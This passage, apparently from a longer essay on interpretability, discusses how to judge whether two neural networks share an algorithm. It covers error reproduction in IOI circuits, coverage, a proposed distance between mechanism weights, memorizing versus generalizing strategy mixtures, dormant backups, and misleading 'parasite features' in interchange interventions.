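Of the 137 additional errors that the larger circuit reproduced, 107 depended on the object in the sentence. They disappeared when the added heads received information about "snack" instead of the original object, such as "bone". Passing only the altered S-inhibition signal to the original circuit's name movers reproduced 120 of the 137 errors. So most of these errors seem to come from the usual copying steps receiving a misleading signal, rather than from a separate algorithm.

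Two networks could therefore share an algorithm for IOI but make different mistakes because different words disturb it. Reporting coverage separately for right and wrong answers would show this. The coverage studies so far can't show it, because Pîslar and colleagues' networks made no errors and *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* considered only examples that the network got right.

### New kinds of input

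In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue that a good explanation should also predict what a system will do on untested inputs. In their example, a child sees two pairs of pictures and decides whether the pairs have the same relation, meaning that the pictures match in both pairs or differ in both. A child who succeeds with shapes and faces might be judging each pair and then comparing the two judgments. If so, she should also succeed with arrows that point up or down. If she fails, her earlier success did not show that she has the general ability.

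This is a serious objection to coverage as a criterion. A combination of many algorithms could cover every tested input but make no prediction about the arrows, because nothing determines which algorithm applies to them. A single algorithm that covers 85% of inputs might predict more.

Geiger, Harding and Icard also note that a simpler, less accurate algorithm can be the better explanation. Suppose a network follows a rule but confuses one pair of inputs. An algorithm with that confusion built in would match the network perfectly, but it would not explain why the network's answer is a mistake.

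A researcher can reconcile this with the demand that a circuit reproduce errors by stating a simple algorithm and separately describing what disturbs it, as the IOI results allow. The researcher could then compare two networks by testing whether the same algorithm extends to the same new inputs in both, and whether the same things disturb it.

### Comparing weights input by input

Coverage assigns each input to one algorithm, which doesn't suit networks that combine several mechanisms in one answer, as in entity binding. A natural alternative is to compare how much each mechanism contributes to each answer. The following measure is a proposal, not an established method. If a_k(x) and b_k(x) are the weights of mechanism k on input x in the two networks, and each network's weights add up to 1 on every input, then

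distance = average over inputs of ½ × [|a_1(x) − b_1(x)| + |a_2(x) − b_2(x)| + ...]

The distance is 0 if the networks use the same mixture on every input and 1 if they never share a mechanism. If each input uses only one mechanism, it equals the share of inputs on which the networks differ. Some examples with two mechanisms, P and Q:

| First network | Second network | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 60% P on every input | 55% P on every input | 0.05 |
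| 50% P on every input | Only P on half the inputs, only Q on the rest | 0.5 |
| Only P on half the inputs, only Q on the rest | The reverse | 1 |

In the last two rows, both networks have average weights of 50%, so comparing averages would show no difference. In the earlier example of three networks with two names, network 1 would be at a distance of 0.11 from network 3 and 0.85 from network 2.

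Using a distance also makes the failure of transitivity less of a problem. The distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Small differences can still add up along a chain, but this doesn't force us to call A and C both the same and not the same.

To use the measure, researchers must first match the mechanisms, so that P means the same thing in both networks. That requires judging whether two mechanisms are the same, which is the original question at a smaller scale. For example, the relation heads for factual recall in the two Pythia models share a label but compute different things, so treating them as one mechanism would make the networks look more similar than they are.

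The weights must also be on the same scale, so the fitted weights for entity binding cannot be compared directly. Components that work against the right answer are also difficult to handle because their contributions are negative. One could treat them as a separate mechanism and use the absolute value of each contribution, but this choice affects the result.

Measurement noise also increases the distance. Suppose there are two mechanisms, and the error in each measured weight has a standard deviation of 0.1 and is independent for each input. Measuring the same network twice would give an average distance of about 0.11. Researchers should therefore compare the distance between two networks with the distance between repeated measurements of one.

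### The same strategies in different proportions

Some networks appear to differ mainly in how much they rely on each strategy. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies how small transformers learn from examples in their input. In one task, each input is a series of balls drawn from an urn, and the network predicts the next color. The training inputs come from a fixed number of urns.

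Two strategies make sense here. A memorizing strategy assumes that the balls came from one of the training urns and works out which ones are likely. A generalizing strategy allows for any urn and relies mainly on the frequencies of the colors so far. Wurgaft and colleagues model the network's prediction as

prediction = w × memorizing prediction + (1 − w) × generalizing prediction

The weight w depends on the number of training urns, D, and the amount of training, N:

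log(w / (1 − w)) = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

ΔL is how much better the memorizing strategy predicts the training data, and the last term penalizes its greater complexity. With few urns, the network soon memorizes. With an intermediate number, it generalizes at first, then gradually shifts toward memorizing. With many urns, the shift takes much longer.

For each setting, only three numbers (α, β and γ) were fitted to the networks' predictions. The formula then predicted the networks' outputs with an average R² of 0.97 on a regression task and a rank correlation of 0.97 on the urns.

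Suppose w, the weight on the memorizing strategy, is 0.8 in one network and 0.4 in another. The networks then use the same two strategies in different proportions, with a distance of 0.4. This description is more informative than the labels they would get under the majority criterion, which are "memorizer" for the first and "generalizer" for the second. If the memorizing strategy gives red a probability of 0.9 and the generalizing strategy gives it 0.6, the first network gives red a probability of 0.84 and the second 0.72. The difference in weights affects predictions only on inputs where the two strategies give different probabilities.

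The main limitation is that the weights describe only the network's outputs. A network whose predictions lie between the two strategies might run both and average them, or it might have a single mechanism that produces intermediate predictions. To tell these apart, researchers would have to try to find the two strategies inside the network and change one without changing the other. The fit also covers only series drawn from the training urns, so two networks with the same w could still respond differently to a new urn.

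### Networks that differ only in a backup

Suppose two networks are identical except that one has a perfectly dormant backup. Whether they are the same depends on the tests:

| Test | Without a backup | With a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs | Right | Right |
| Swapping internal states between ordinary inputs | Follows the inserted state | Follows the inserted state |
| Ablating the main mechanism | Wrong | Right |
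| Ablating the main mechanism and the backup | Wrong | Wrong |

The two networks match on ordinary inputs but differ under ablation. Interchange interventions don't reveal the difference because they insert states from ordinary inputs, and the main mechanism is active on all of those, so no inserted state can switch it off. A coverage score based on these swaps would therefore be the same for both networks, and even a score of 100% wouldn't distinguish them.

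Neither answer is more correct in general. The networks can be treated as the same for predicting their answers, but not for removing a behavior by deleting the mechanism behind it, since the deletion would work in only one of them. For the second purpose, the comparison should include ablations, after a search for backups with a method such as conditional co-ablation.

### Which interventions should count

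Swaps can also make a network appear to use an algorithm that it doesn't. Researchers rarely swap single neurons, since networks spread information over many of them. Instead, they search for a translation of the internal state in which one part corresponds to the algorithm's stored value, then swap that part.

If any translation is allowed, the test cannot distinguish between algorithms. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that, under mild assumptions, for any algorithm and any sufficiently large network that solves the task, some translation maps the algorithm onto the network. Every algorithm would then have full coverage in every such network.

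One common response, allowing only linear translations, is not enough, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. They imagine a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects, and add a neuron that registers whether the subject is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect any answer, but a swap can still make it look as if the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

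For example, suppose the gender neuron is 4 for "man" and −4 for "woman". Another direction in the internal state is 1 for both, and the model outputs "is" when it is positive and "are" when it is negative. A misleading translation defines the stored value as the sum of the two, which is 5 for "man" and −3 for "woman", and keeps their difference fixed during a swap. If we replace the stored value for "man" with the −3 from "woman", the difference stays at 3, so the gender neuron becomes 0 and the other direction becomes −3. The model then outputs "are" because the swap moved information from a neuron that doesn't affect the output into a direction that does.

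Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It requires one direction that separates the inputs and another that changes the output, but the model need not connect the two. They found a working translation for this false gender rule in Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a linear change to two dimensions.

The same method found a more plausible variable in Llama-3.1-8B, the carry in addition. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 because 7 + 4 is more than 9. Inserting the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and such swaps often worked. But removing the two dimensions that the swaps relied on only reduced the model's accuracy on sums from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model seems to rely little on them in normal addition.

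Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that self-repair could hide the loss in this check, so a small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the model wasn't using those dimensions. They also have geometric evidence. For the carry, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer, while the two could line up for a real feature (whether the subject is singular or plural).

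Geiger, Harding and Icard do not want to rule out unusual translations entirely, because even these let a researcher control the output. They argue that the choice of translation should depend on what the explanation is for. A translation that reflects how the network itself organizes information is more likely to keep working on new inputs.

This suggests choosing the permitted translations before comparing two networks and using the same ones for both. Researchers could also test a control algorithm that neither network plausibly uses, such as the gender rule. If the control covers nearly as many inputs as the real candidate, high coverage in both networks is weak evidence that they share an algorithm. Sutter and colleagues ran a similar control for addition. They could also make the carry signal change the answer by amounts other than ten, which carrying a 1 would never do.
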